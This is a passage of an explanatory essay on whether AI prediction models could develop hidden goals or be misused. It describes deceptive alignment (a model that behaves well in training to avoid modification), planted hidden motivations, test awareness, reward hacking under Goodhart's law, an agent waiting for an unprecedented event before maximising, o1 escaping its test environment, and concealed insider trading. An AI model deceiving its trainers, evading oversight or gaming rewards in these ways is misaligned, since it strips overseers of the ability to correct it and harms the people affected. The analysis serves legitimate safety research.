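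Boeken and colleagues propose two solutions. The first adds the decision-maker's own interests to the score, which rewards honesty but deliberately gives the forecaster a stake in the outcome. The second scores the forecast only on its gap from the probabilities it produced. In the bank example, forecasts of 0.3 and 0.95 would both get a perfect score, so the forecaster would have no reason to prefer the panic. But estimating that gap requires several outcomes under the same forecast, and a run on a particular bank may happen only once.

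### What fixed data leaves undecided

Training on data that already exists is a much easier remedy. Old text and weather records do not react to a network's predictions, so trying to steer them during training can only add loss, as porby argues. Oesterheld and colleagues found something similar for several procedures that do use live outcomes. If each update treats the latest outcomes as given and adjusts only the forecast, the forecasts can settle at or near a self-consistent value, but the procedure does not favor the value that is easiest to predict. Which value they reach depends on accidents such as the starting point. Demski's mathematician was pointing at this difference between fitting forecasts to outcomes and choosing forecasts that make outcomes easier to predict.

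Training on fixed data therefore removes the direct incentive to announce a panic, but the question about the bank still has two right answers, and a predictor trained on old records may give neither. Suppose 60% of similar banks in its records suffered runs, when nobody published forecasts, so it forecasts 0.6. Once the newspaper prints that figure, depositors rush to withdraw and the probability of a run rises to 0.95. The forecast has caused a panic even though training never rewarded the predictor for causing one.

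porby accepts in his *FAQ* that a prediction about something it will itself influence could in principle be free to vary. His reply is that the context almost never leaves it free. Even a short prompt contains a great deal of information, and different prompts will lead to different self-consistent answers. To cause systematic harm, a predictor would have to pick the harmful answer again and again across unrelated contexts, and he sees nothing in ordinary prediction training that would bend it that far. As a weak and partly joking demonstration, he gave GPT-4 a prompt that called for this kind of prediction. In eight runs it gave five different words, most often "mirror", and after a very small change to the prompt it guessed correctly every time.

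This is a good reply to the fear that a predictor will use its freedom to pursue a goal. It is less reassuring about the bank, where context makes the forecast more predictable but not safe to publish. A rumour mentioned in the prompt might settle the forecast at 0.95, or the old records might settle it at 0.6, and publishing either would start the run.

Bengio and colleagues separate the question of what a forecast would cause from the choice of which forecast to publish. Their Scientist AI treats each published answer as an intervention, meaning a change that someone makes to the world from outside. They write the condition for a self-consistent answer q to a question y in context x as

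q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q))

Here Q is the Predictor's estimate, Q̃ is the published answer, and "do" marks the intervention. For the bank, the Predictor would estimate the probability of a run if the newspaper printed 0.3, if it printed 0.6, and so on. The intervention may change the Predictor's estimates of later events but not of earlier ones. Printing 0.95 may frighten depositors, but it is not evidence that the bank was already in trouble.

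The scaffold, the separate code that controls what the system releases, would find that both 0.3 and 0.95 are self-consistent. It would then choose between them using written rules that people can audit, such as a rule that selects the safer answer. If no answer is self-consistent, as in the Covid-19 example, the scaffold can publish the one that comes closest to being so.

This approach relies on the Predictor to predict how people will react to its forecasts, and old records contain little evidence about that. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small, artificial situations in which forecasts influence outcomes, and adding the results to the training data. It is uncertain how well a system could generalise from these to a real bank run. A system that estimates the effect of every possible announcement would also help someone who wanted to cause a panic.

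### When the outputs come back as data

A dataset stays fixed only until developers replace it. Suppose the first bank model publishes 0.6 for a group of shaky banks, and 95% of them suffer runs. The developers train a second model on that record, and it learns to predict 0.95. If the first model had published 0.4, only 30% of the banks would have suffered runs, and the second model would have learned to predict 0.3. The second model is accurate in both cases, and later models will make the same prediction. The first model's error therefore has a lasting effect on how many banks suffer runs, even though every model learned from fixed data.

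Perdomo and colleagues call this procedure repeated risk minimisation. In the coin example, a model trained before anyone published a forecast predicts 0.70. Its successors predict 0.74, 0.748 and 0.7496, approaching the self-consistent forecast of 0.75. They never reach 0.83, which would score better. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges in this way if people react mildly enough to changes in the model and the loss function has a suitable shape. Otherwise it may never converge.

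*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases where the world reacts more strongly to predictions and repeated retraining can converge on the model with the highest loss of all. A system that steered the world to improve its score would aim for the lowest loss. So feedback through later datasets is dangerous mainly because nobody controls where it leads, and much less because it teaches models to seek influence.

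A record of accurate forecasts will not reveal whether the forecasts caused the outcomes. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape the data, yet whose predictions no practical test could tell apart from the true outcomes. The second bank model would look excellent by that standard. Someone would have to publish different forecasts, or none, for similar banks to discover that the model's forecasts were causing the runs.

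*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of this research, describes newer versions of repeated risk minimisation that limit how far the model can move at each retraining. These limits prevent large jumps, but they don't ensure that the model settles somewhere good. The survey also warns that such methods may implicitly favour models whose data vary less, which would be a mild form of the pull towards predictable people in Demski's story.

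Choosing between models by their results after release brings back the direct incentive. If some versions of the bank model predict 0.3 for the shaky banks and others predict 0.95, developers who keep the version with the lowest loss on the actual outcomes will keep one that causes panics. They do by hand what population-based training did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, and the result is the same however harmless each network's own training was.

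User ratings create a similar problem. Krueger and colleagues point out that when people's feedback drives training, a system can score better by making people want things that are easier to provide. A company that keeps whichever version of a chatbot brings users back most often could select for this behavior without training the chatbot to do it. The recommender simulation by Krueger and colleagues makes that plausible, but it used a tiny network and simulated users, so it cannot show how strong the effect would be in a commercial language model.

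Bengio and colleagues require consequence invariance, which forbids developers from choosing between models in this way. Developers may still add what happened after a release to a later dataset. If that dataset includes both the published forecasts and the bank runs, a later Predictor could learn that the forecasts helped cause the runs. The rule covers the training process, but selection can also happen outside it. If customers abandon a forecaster whose predictions fail and its rival survives, customers have selected a model by its results, even if both companies followed the rule.

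## Whether a predictor could contain a hidden goal-seeker

Even if developers trained a predictor only on old text and never chose between versions by their results, they could not tell from its score how it works inside, as with Shah's two noughts-and-crosses programs. It might still contain a search for ways to reach some goal.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes how a predictor could come to contain a hidden goal-seeker. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in without searching for anything, so it is not an optimiser. Training is an optimiser because it searches for network settings with a low loss. If training finds a network that also runs a search, that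 network is an inner optimiser, and nobody wrote its objective.

### When search helps

A few fixed rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly. Chess has far too many positions for that, so strong programs search. Hubinger and colleagues describe the difference with a simple model, in which training can either tune a network's responses to particular kinds of situation or build a search that works in all of them. They measure both in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Suppose training has P bits to spend, N kinds of situation need completely different responses, and a search worth x bits costs f(x) bits to build. Each kind of situation then gets

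(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is 10x². With two kinds of situation, the best search provides only 0.1 bits, and the total stays at about 500. With 100 kinds, the best search provides 5 bits and raises the total from 10 to 12.5. With 200 kinds, the total is highest when training puts everything into search, which doubles it from 5 to 10.

Human writing covers an enormous variety of situations, which, under this model, makes search more likely in a network trained to predict that writing. People also plan, and a network that predicts them well may need some machinery for planning. On the other hand, search takes many steps, and a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. Training also changes a network a little at a time, so it can produce search only if a partial version already improves the network's predictions.

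That last obstacle can sometimes be overcome. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that ordinary training can teach a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to search a maze-like set of connected points. The transformer follows each path until it fails, then backs up. In the paper's construction, a network with k layers looks ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, or 5 steps for 5 layers and 129 for 10. The proof relies on carefully chosen examples with the reasoning written out, so it does not show that training on ordinary text would have the same effect.

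A network can run an internal search without having a goal in the world. For example, it might search through the possible meanings of an ambiguous sentence for the one that best fits the rest of the page. The objective of that search concerns only the text. A predictor would stop being goal-agnostic if it used search to pursue an objective outside the text, whatever the prompt.

### Why a good score can't reveal the objective

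Training scores a network's outputs, not its objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training a network to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. A network that looks for doors and one that looks for red things get the same score. They behave differently only in a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red.

In that example the network fails by accident. Hubinger and colleagues worry more about deceptive alignment, in which a network does well in training because doing so serves an objective other than the one it is being trained for. Their example is a robot on a small grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will run five times, and its developers can modify it only after the first and second runs. If it goes to B on the first run, they will change its objective to A, and it will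 have reached B once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it keeps its objective and can reach B on the other three. A robot that understood this would go to A twice and get a perfect training score.

This requires a network to have an objective that extends beyond the current round of training, to know something about what training rewards, and to expect the threat of modification to end. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a network could meet all three conditions, but leave open how likely that is. Their examples come from reinforcement learning, where a task may require a system to care about later episodes. Prediction training does much less to encourage such an objective, because nothing a network does on one passage can change the next.

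### Agents inside the hypotheses

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described another way for goals to get into a predictor, and Mark Xu developed the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. The argument concerns an ideal predictor, based on the work of the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, that treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where its data came from. Each program starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit of length, so a program 10 bits shorter than another has 1,024 times its weight. The predictor drops the programs that fail to reproduce the data so far and averages the forecasts of the rest by weight. A program's running time does not affect its weight.

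Suppose this predictor has to forecast what a person will type next. One program simulates the person and the room. Another simulates the whole universe from the beginning and then picks out the keyboard. This second program takes vastly longer to run, but its code may be shorter, because the universe may have had a simpler starting point than the room. A third program simulates a different, simpler universe where intelligent beings evolved and built a simulation of ours. If those beings control what the program outputs, they can report the person's typing correctly for years and then change one answer that matters to them, such as which piece of software people should run.

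Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then cheats need not be much longer than one that only predicts correctly, because the cheating doesn't have to be written into it. The program contains only the laws of the simple universe, and the beings work out the strategy for themselves. He estimates that 10 to 1,000 bytes could specify a universe with such beings in it, and that any program that accounts for a real, important use of the predictor would need about a million bytes anyway, so the beings would add little to its length.

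Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, object that the beings don't know which world the predictor is in, so they would have to pick ours by chance from the worlds that are important and exploitable. A program that drew directly from the same set of worlds, with no beings involved, would explain the data equally well, and Cohen and Hutter think it would be much shorter. If it weren't, they add, we should also believe that some such beings have been feeding us our own experiences.

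A defender of the argument could say that defining "important and exploitable" directly might take many bits, whereas the beings can work it out without making the program longer. But intelligence alone would not lead them to spend resources on such a speculative scheme, as Cohen and Hutter point out, so the program may need extra bits to produce beings who would. Nobody has calculated which program is shorter.

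Even if such programs do have a lot of weight, large amounts of data limit the damage. Let w be the starting weight of an honest program. Its forecasts are always part of the average, so over the whole run of data

predictor's total loss ≤ honest program's total loss + ln(1/w)

If the honest program is a million bytes long, the last term is about 5.5 million nats, however much data there is. Giving the correct answer a probability of 1% when the honest program gave it nearly 100% adds about 4.6 nats of loss. The beings could therefore cause at most about 1.2 million such errors. Over ten trillion tokens, that is about one error per eight million tokens.

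This is reassuring if the predictor answers many questions and no single answer matters much. It doesn't help if one wrong answer could be catastrophic, such as faulty code for a system that runs a power grid. It also fails when answers influence later data. If a program forecasts a bank run and the forecast causes one, the program has made no error and loses no weight.

Ordinary language models are far from this ideal, because the computation for one token is too small to simulate a universe. The argument applies more directly to Scientist AI, whose ideal answers use the same kind of weighting. Its safety theorem takes those answers as the standard, so the theorem would not reveal a flaw in them.

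### Would ordinary training remove a hidden goal?

Cohen and Hutter point out that no human has ever taken control of humanity, so a system that did would be a very poor imitation of a human. Since training pushes an imitator hard towards good imitation, they think anyone who predicts that an imitator would take over should justify every step of the argument.

Yudkowsky claims that an oracle needs goals to decide how to think. One of the strongest replies is that such goals need not extend to the outside world. Suppose a predictor does contain a part that chooses what to pay attention to, with the goal of making the current prediction accurate. That part would try to seize more computers only if it expected its choices to affect the outside world. But all its past choices affected only a calculation that ended when the prediction came out, so the simplest account of what its actions affect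 includes only that calculation.

Knowing a great deal about the Earth, including the computer it runs on, would not be enough to change this. To choose between actions, an agent has to work out what would happen if it took each one, including those it won't take. A description of the Earth covers only what actually happens, so the agent would also need a theory of how its choices affect the physical world, which training never required.

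This is a good reply for a network trained on fixed text. It is weaker once training lets a model edit files or use websites, because the model's choices then have visible effects outside the calculation. Cohen and Hutter limit their claim to imitators and regard capable long-term planners as a serious danger.

porby argues that training would remove an emerging goal before the network could hide it. A network with a half-formed goal and no ability to hide it will make worse predictions, and training will push against the goal, much as antichess games push against a fixed preference for chess moves. Hubinger and colleagues describe a way around part of this. Each piece of knowledge about what training rewards can improve a network's performance, so that knowledge could build up gradually. A goal that appeared later might then find the means of hiding already in place. But prediction training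 would do nothing to strengthen a goal that didn't help with prediction, so the goal would have to arise by accident or as a by-product of something useful.

If a hidden goal-seeker did arise, it would also have to survive training. Cohen and Hutter point out that a network with a low loss must contain some part that predicts what a human would write. During training, the goal-seeker contributes only by approving that part's output every time, which takes no intelligence. They expect training to replace the goal-seeker with a fixed "yes", or to reuse its parameters for something that improves predictions.

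They compare it to a network that learns to identify the subjects of pictures and the artists on audio recordings, then trains only on pictures. The network gradually gets worse at identifying artists as the parameters both tasks share adapt to pictures. The goal-seeker could not prevent a similar decline, because it can only approve or reject the output, while training adjusts a huge number of parameters.

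Cohen and Hutter say this argument is not conclusive and depends on the network's architecture. It also assumes that training would tend to change the idle part. If that part doesn't affect the loss, the loss doesn't push it in any direction, and it might survive for a long time. The argument also wouldn't apply to a goal-seeker that did useful work, such as searching for the best reading of a difficult passage, because it wouldn't be idle.

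### Does it matter how many goals would fit?

Hubinger and colleagues argue that if many objectives fit the training data, most inner optimisers that score well will have the wrong one. They are right about the proportion, but training does not pick at random from all the networks that fit the data.

Suppose a network must learn a yes-or-no rule for 1,024 inputs and is trained on the right answers for 900 of them. Those answers fit 2¹²⁴ rules (about 2 × 10³⁷), but only one of these is right about all the other inputs. A rule picked at random from these would get about half of the unseen inputs right. Trained networks often do far better when the true rule is simple. Hubinger and colleagues themselves cite evidence that networks tend to fit simple functions.

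A better count would give simpler networks more weight. In a rough model, each extra bit of description makes a network half as likely. About a million goals (2²⁰) can each be written in 20 bits, and including any one of them makes a network about a million times less likely, so the number of goals cancels out. The comparison then depends on the machinery for pursuing a goal and hiding it. If that machinery takes 10 bits, the hidden goal-seekers together are about a thousand times less likely than the plain predictor, but if it also makes the rest of the network 20 bits shorter, they are about a thousand times more likely.

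The dispute therefore depends on whether a goal-seeker that imitates a predictor could be simpler than a predictor. One reason to think so, given by Hubinger and colleagues, is that a general search can replace a long list of separate rules. A method for solving any maze, for example, can be shorter than a list of turns for one long maze. But a goal-seeker that has to pass for a text predictor needs nearly all of the predictor's information about how people write. A plain predictor could also use any search that helped predict text, without the extra goal. So the plain predictor is likely to be simpler, at least in this model.

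Actual training doesn't follow this model exactly, and which networks it can reach also depends on where it starts. The safety bound for Scientist AI accounts for the count (R_shell) and the effect of training (C_bad) separately.

### What researchers have found inside models

Examining a network's internals would give better evidence than testing its behaviour, because behavioural tests can reveal a hidden goal only on inputs that somebody thinks to try. A hidden goal-seeker should contain a representation of some outcome in the world that influences its outputs in many unrelated contexts.

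Finding such a representation would not be enough, since a model may not use it. Hanna and Ameisen illustrate this with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", but it doesn't need that representation to write "is", so the representation would not count as a plan by their definition. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a similar causal definition.

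In ordinary text, models seem to prepare very little for distant words. Ma and Rui trained simple classifiers to predict upcoming words from a model's activations. For a word eight tokens ahead, the classifiers did no better than guesses based on how common each word was. They did much better at predicting the rhyme in couplets, even though it was on average about as far away. Only Gemma-3-27B clearly used this information at the line break. Most of it got there through five attention heads, which are components that carry information from one token to another. When Ma and Rui altered only what those five heads carried from the rhyme word, the model switched to a different rhyme 57% of the time, almost as often as when they replaced the entire activation at the line break.

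Hanna and Ameisen tried to change the rhymes Qwen-3 models wrote by strengthening the internal features for a different sound. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to it fit the new rhyme no better than the original words did. The models also used different mechanisms for different tasks. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan piecemeal, wherever planning most reduces the loss. These results are evidence against a single, general search in these models, but the largest model they examined internally had only 14 billion parameters.

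Anthropic researchers Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. They reused the "grab it" line from the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the description of Opus 4.6's activation at the end of the line again mentioned a rabbit. They then edited the description to mention a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house".

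Planning a rhyme helps a network predict what people write, just as choosing "an" before "accountant" does. It is not evidence that the network has a goal that persists after the poem ends.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a more directly relevant test. Researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden motivation, which led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An AI auditor then tried to work out the motivation without seeing the training data. It succeeded 12–15% of the time with the new descriptions and less than 3% with other tools.

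The descriptions also suggested that Claude recognised when it was being tested on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but thought it was being tested in under 1% of ordinary conversations. This bears on one of the conditions for deceptive alignment, because a model that can tell when it is being tested could behave differently at other times. But a model can recognise a test without having a goal to protect, and these models had much more training than prediction alone. The descriptions can also be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions sometimes included details that were not in the text, and checked their conclusions by other methods.

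Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, doubt that current methods can handle the most serious failures. A more direct test of the dispute would use networks trained only to predict fixed text. Researchers could look for a representation of the same outcome across unrelated passages, remove it, and check whether the loss stayed the same while behaviour on unfamiliar inputs changed. Finding such a representation would be strong evidence against porby's position, but finding none would support it only slightly, because the best result in Anthropic's test still missed a deliberately planted motivation 85% of the time.

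## What happens when people optimise with a predictor

Even if a predictor has no hidden goal-seeker inside it, people can use it to pursue their own goals. A fund manager can ask a language model for a profitable trading plan, and the model can supply one by predicting what a successful plan looks like. The more profit the manager asks for, the more the plan resembles one chosen by a system that pursues profit above all else.

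### Asking for success

Bayes' rule shows how a request for success changes a prediction:

P(action | success) ∝ P(action) × P(success | action)

The first factor on the right is how common the action ordinarily is, and the second is how often it works. The sign ∝ means that the products must still be rescaled to add up to one.

Suppose one trading plan in 1,000 relies on inside information and the rest are honest. An honest plan has a 50% chance of earning at least 5% in a year, and a crooked one has a 90% chance. If the manager asks for a plan that earned at least 5%, the predictor will produce a crooked one about 0.2% of the time. Now suppose the manager asks for a plan that doubled the fund. If honest plans do that one time in 10,000 and crooked plans 30% of the time, three quarters of the predictor's answers will be crooked. The predictor's model of trading is the same in both cases,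 so the difference comes entirely from the manager's request.

Engineers can turn this into a general method for building agents. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a framework called control as inference, which gives each step of a model an extra variable recording whether that step was optimal. If someone sets all these variables to "yes" and asks which actions were taken, the model gives the action probabilities of an optimal agent, with some randomness left in.

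Reinforcement learning on a language model can amount to the same calculation. Developers usually reward the model for good answers and penalise it for drifting away from the original predictor. They measure the drift by the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new model's probabilities and the old one's. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the ideal result of this training is

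π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Here π₀(x) is the original predictor's probability for the text x, r(x) is the reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The reward corresponds to P(success | action). Suppose a predictor gives one answer a probability of 99% and another 1%, and their rewards are 0 and 1 respectively. The second answer's probability rises to 2.7% when β is 1 and to 99.6% when β is 0.1.

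With no penalty, the best strategy is to give the highest-scoring text every time. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly. They also describe a yes-or-no version, in which software discards every unacceptable answer and keeps the relative probabilities of the others, which is ordinary conditioning on success. So a demanding prompt and mild reinforcement learning can have the same effect on what a predictor writes, although the formula doesn't show what the network learns internally.

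Very demanding requests create a further problem, because the predictor's output depends on how the requested document would most plausibly have come about. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers asking for a complete solution to AI alignment. Suppose the chance that people write one this year is one in a billion, while the chance that a secret superhuman AI writes one is one in 100 million. Given such a document, a predictor would assign about a 91% probability to the AI having written it, and would continue it as that AI would. It might also treat the document as a joke or the prompt as made up. The paper suggests labelling the training text with real dates and web addresses, so that users can specify a trustworthy source. It also notes that the predictor might continue the document as if it came from a world where alignment research was further along, which would limit how strange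 its answers become.

### Why the best score misleads

The manager can't condition on success itself, because nobody knows yet which plans will succeed. People have to use a score instead, such as a test on past data or the rating of a reward model (a model trained to imitate human raters). Optimising for such a score is subject to Goodhart's law.

Suppose an answer's score is its true value plus an error. Value and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average, so the best of 1,000 answers scores about 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. Value and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average half of any score is value:

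E[value | score = s] = s/2

The winning answer is therefore worth about 2.3. Somebody who took the score at face value would expect twice as much as they got.

In this example, choosing from more answers still produces a better one. The best of a million answers scores about 6.9 and is worth about 3.4. A less accurate measure widens the gap between score and value. If the errors were three times as spread out, the best of 1,000 answers would score 10.3 and be worth 1.0, a tenth of its score.

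Half the score is value because two fairly lucky draws are much more common than one extremely lucky draw. A value of 2.3 with an error of 2.3 is about 200 times as likely as a value of 0 with an error of 4.6. This depends on how quickly large errors become rare in a normal distribution.

Some errors have a heavy tail, which means that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential as the size of the error grows. Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x², for any x above 1. An error of at least 40 then occurs about once in 1,600 answers, while a value of at least 20 occurs only about once in 10⁸⁸. If an answer scores 40, the cause is almost certainly error alone. The best-scoring of 1,000 answers is worth less than 0.1 on average, and the best-scoring of a million less than 0.01, so a user could do about as well by picking an answer at random.

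*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. If the error is independent of value and its tail is sufficiently heavier than value's, raising the score that an answer must reach eventually brings the average value back to where it started. If the independent error has a light enough tail and value has no upper limit, the average value instead grows without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also traces the outcome to the tail of the error. It distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which extra optimisation is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm.

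Penalising drift from the original predictor doesn't solve the problem. If the reward measure's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can behave normally almost all the time and very occasionally give an answer that the measure enormously overrates. This barely changes the KL divergence from the original predictor, but it can raise the average reward without limit.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens with each, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random strings was ambiguous. They also searched for strings that the larger reward model would score too highly. Using the best of these 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03 and would require more than 13 nats of KL divergence. That is encouraging,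 but the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

Light-tailed errors don't guarantee that selecting for higher scores will keep finding better answers if the error depends on an answer's value. In one example, the measure is wrong only for middling answers, those with values between −1 and 1, and its errors are twice as spread out as the values. Almost all very high scores then go to middling answers, so selecting harder never raises the average value of the selected answers above 1. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) therefore drops the assumption that error and value are independent.

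### Four ways for a measure to fail

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises a widely used classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, which separates four forms of Goodhart's law:

- Regressional: the score contains error, so selecting for a high score also selects for error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.
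- Extremal: hard optimisation reaches unusual cases, where the score no longer tracks value as it did in ordinary ones.
- Causal: the score and the value go together, but raising the score does not raise the value. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers tend to be longer, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative.
- Adversarial: an agent manipulates the score for its own ends.

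The example with two normal distributions is regressional, which *Embedded Agency* considers the easiest form to deal with, since the user can apply Bayes' rule and halve the score. The extremal form is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply as a system gets stronger. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* excluded the adversarial form on the grounds that its models were too weak to scheme against the measure, and warned against extrapolating its results to models that could. A predictor without goals has no reason to manipulate a score, but a character it simulates might.

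In practice, the true quality of the chosen answers often rises for a while and then falls as selection gets stricter. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder is usually the one who overestimated the prize the most. The paper studies best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and software keeps the one with the highest score. It proves that, under fairly general conditions, average true quality either keeps moving in one direction as n grows or reverses exactly once. There is then a single best amount of selection, and the paper gives an algorithm for finding it, though the algorithm needs some examples whose true quality is known.

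A softer method picks among the n answers at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × score), so that one overrated answer isn't always chosen. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots, choosing among 75 candidate actions each time. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. Moderately soft selection added eight or nine percentage points, while very soft selection lost most of that gain. No single setting was best for both safe completion and avoiding violations under every kind of error, so the paper calls the method a modest mitigation. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) finds the same rise and fall in language models and proposes a more pessimistic way of scoring answers.

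### Choosing from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a different limit on optimisation called quantilisation. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take. It ranks them by expected utility and picks one at random from, say, the top 10% or 1%. In the example with two normal distributions, a random answer from the top 1% is worth about 1.9 on average, compared with 2.3 for the best of 1,000.

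In return for the lost value, the user gets a guarantee that a quantiliser drawing from the top 1% makes no action more than 100 times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If ordinary people's actions would cause a disaster once in a million times, the quantiliser's would cause one at most once in 10,000. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports Taylor's general result that, on average, the top-10% version does at most 10 times as much harm as the base distribution, and the top-1% version at most 100 times as much. A maximiser has no such limit, because it takes the highest-scoring action however unusual that action is.

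The guarantee covers a single choice. If a project involves six decisions and the system quantilises each at 10%, the multiplier can reach 10⁶, enough to turn a one-in-a-million disaster into a near certainty. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games, and that much depends on the choice of base distribution.

The base distribution also has to make the system unlikely to hand its task to a maximiser. Taylor hoped this would be bizarre enough that a quantiliser would rarely do it. It is less bizarre now that people routinely give work to AI agents, and a base distribution drawn from what people do today would include it.

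A predictor, which seems a natural source for the base distribution, is least reliable at estimating what people do in new situations. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that a cautious imitator has to give some probability to actions the person it imitates would never take, because it hasn't seen enough to rule them out. Prediction training hardly discourages this, since giving 0.1% to an action that a person never takes adds only about 0.001 nats of loss per decision. Yet a quantiliser drawing from the top 1% could take that action up to 10% of the time.

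The same weakness affects the KL penalty. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal Bayesian imitator, which gives more weight to simpler explanations. One hypothesis it must include is that the person will behave as usual until some unprecedented event and then do whatever maximises the reward. If that takes 100 more bits to write down than "the person will behave as usual", the imitator gives it at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times as much weight. No past behaviour counts against it, since the event has never happened. An agent trained with the penalty can therefore wait for the event and then switch to maximising, which adds only about 100 bits of KL divergence in total, or 0.01 bits per token over 10,000 tokens. More training data reduces the problem extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep happening.

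Real networks aren't ideal Bayesian imitators, so Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned an open language model, Mixtral-8x7B, with reinforcement learning. The original model tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and the tuned model exploited this. They call the result bad but not catastrophic, and say current systems are too weak to show the full failure. They propose using an imitator that requests help when it is unsure, though nobody can yet build one at a practical scale.

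porby doesn't recommend quantilisers for a badly specified target either. In his *FAQ*, he notes that one drawing on human-like actions could still behave like a tireless human psychopath. He would rather not write down a target at all, and let the predictor infer what users want from the context. This avoids the arithmetic of Goodhart's law to the extent that the predictor understands the request. Users who then generate 1,000 answers and keep the one with the highest score bring it back.

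### Whether bad aim is bad for business

porby argues that commercial pressure will favour his approach. Since he expects badly aimed optimisers to prove useless well before they become lethal, he doesn't expect companies that want a profit to settle on them while better products are available.

The experiments with best-of-n sampling partly support his view. A company that measures the true quality of its product will notice when selecting harder starts to lower it, and will ease off. But the company can only find the point where quality peaks if it can measure quality, and reaching that point may already involve a good deal of optimisation. Where a score is accurate, as when a proof checker verifies each step, hard optimisation is useful and the company has good reason to continue.

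A system aimed at the wrong goal may still do the job its owner wanted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how OpenAI's o1 once broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. A user who only cared about getting the tests to run would have found that useful.

A commenter on the *FAQ* illustrates this with a trading company that tells an AI system to maximise profits. If the system trades on inside information and hides it well, the company makes money and other investors bear the cost, so the people who could correct the badly chosen objective are not the ones it harms. Cohen and colleagues mention a similar case, in which systems that choose links on social media got more clicks but also affected users in ways the designers never intended.

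The commenter's second objection is that a company may learn too late. Markets correct reckless products if many small failures come before a large one, but the large one could come first. porby replied that he expects many early failures, with severe ones rarer, and that these failures and legal liability would frighten irresponsible companies into taking some care, though this would not guarantee safety. His reply answers the second objection better than the first, because fear of liability does little to deter a company whose system leaves no evidence.

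### Tools and agents

The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that competition will push people from predictors to agents even if predictors are safer. He was answering Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had suggested in 2011 that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. Google Maps finds the best-scoring route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it.

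Gwern's economic argument is that keeping a person in charge of decisions slows things down. If a person's approval takes up half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of the whole process. The person also contributes less as the AI improves. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves, but by around 2007 human errors, including misclicks, decided more and more games. Gwern adds that customers want advice only as a means to a result. For example, drivers want to reach their destination and would happily let the car drive itself.

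He also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose its own data, experiments and tools will learn more than one that has to use what it is given. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, but it became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that no human game contained. An agent can also do anything a tool can, since it can choose only to answer questions. With enough experience to learn when acting helps, it should therefore perform at least as well.

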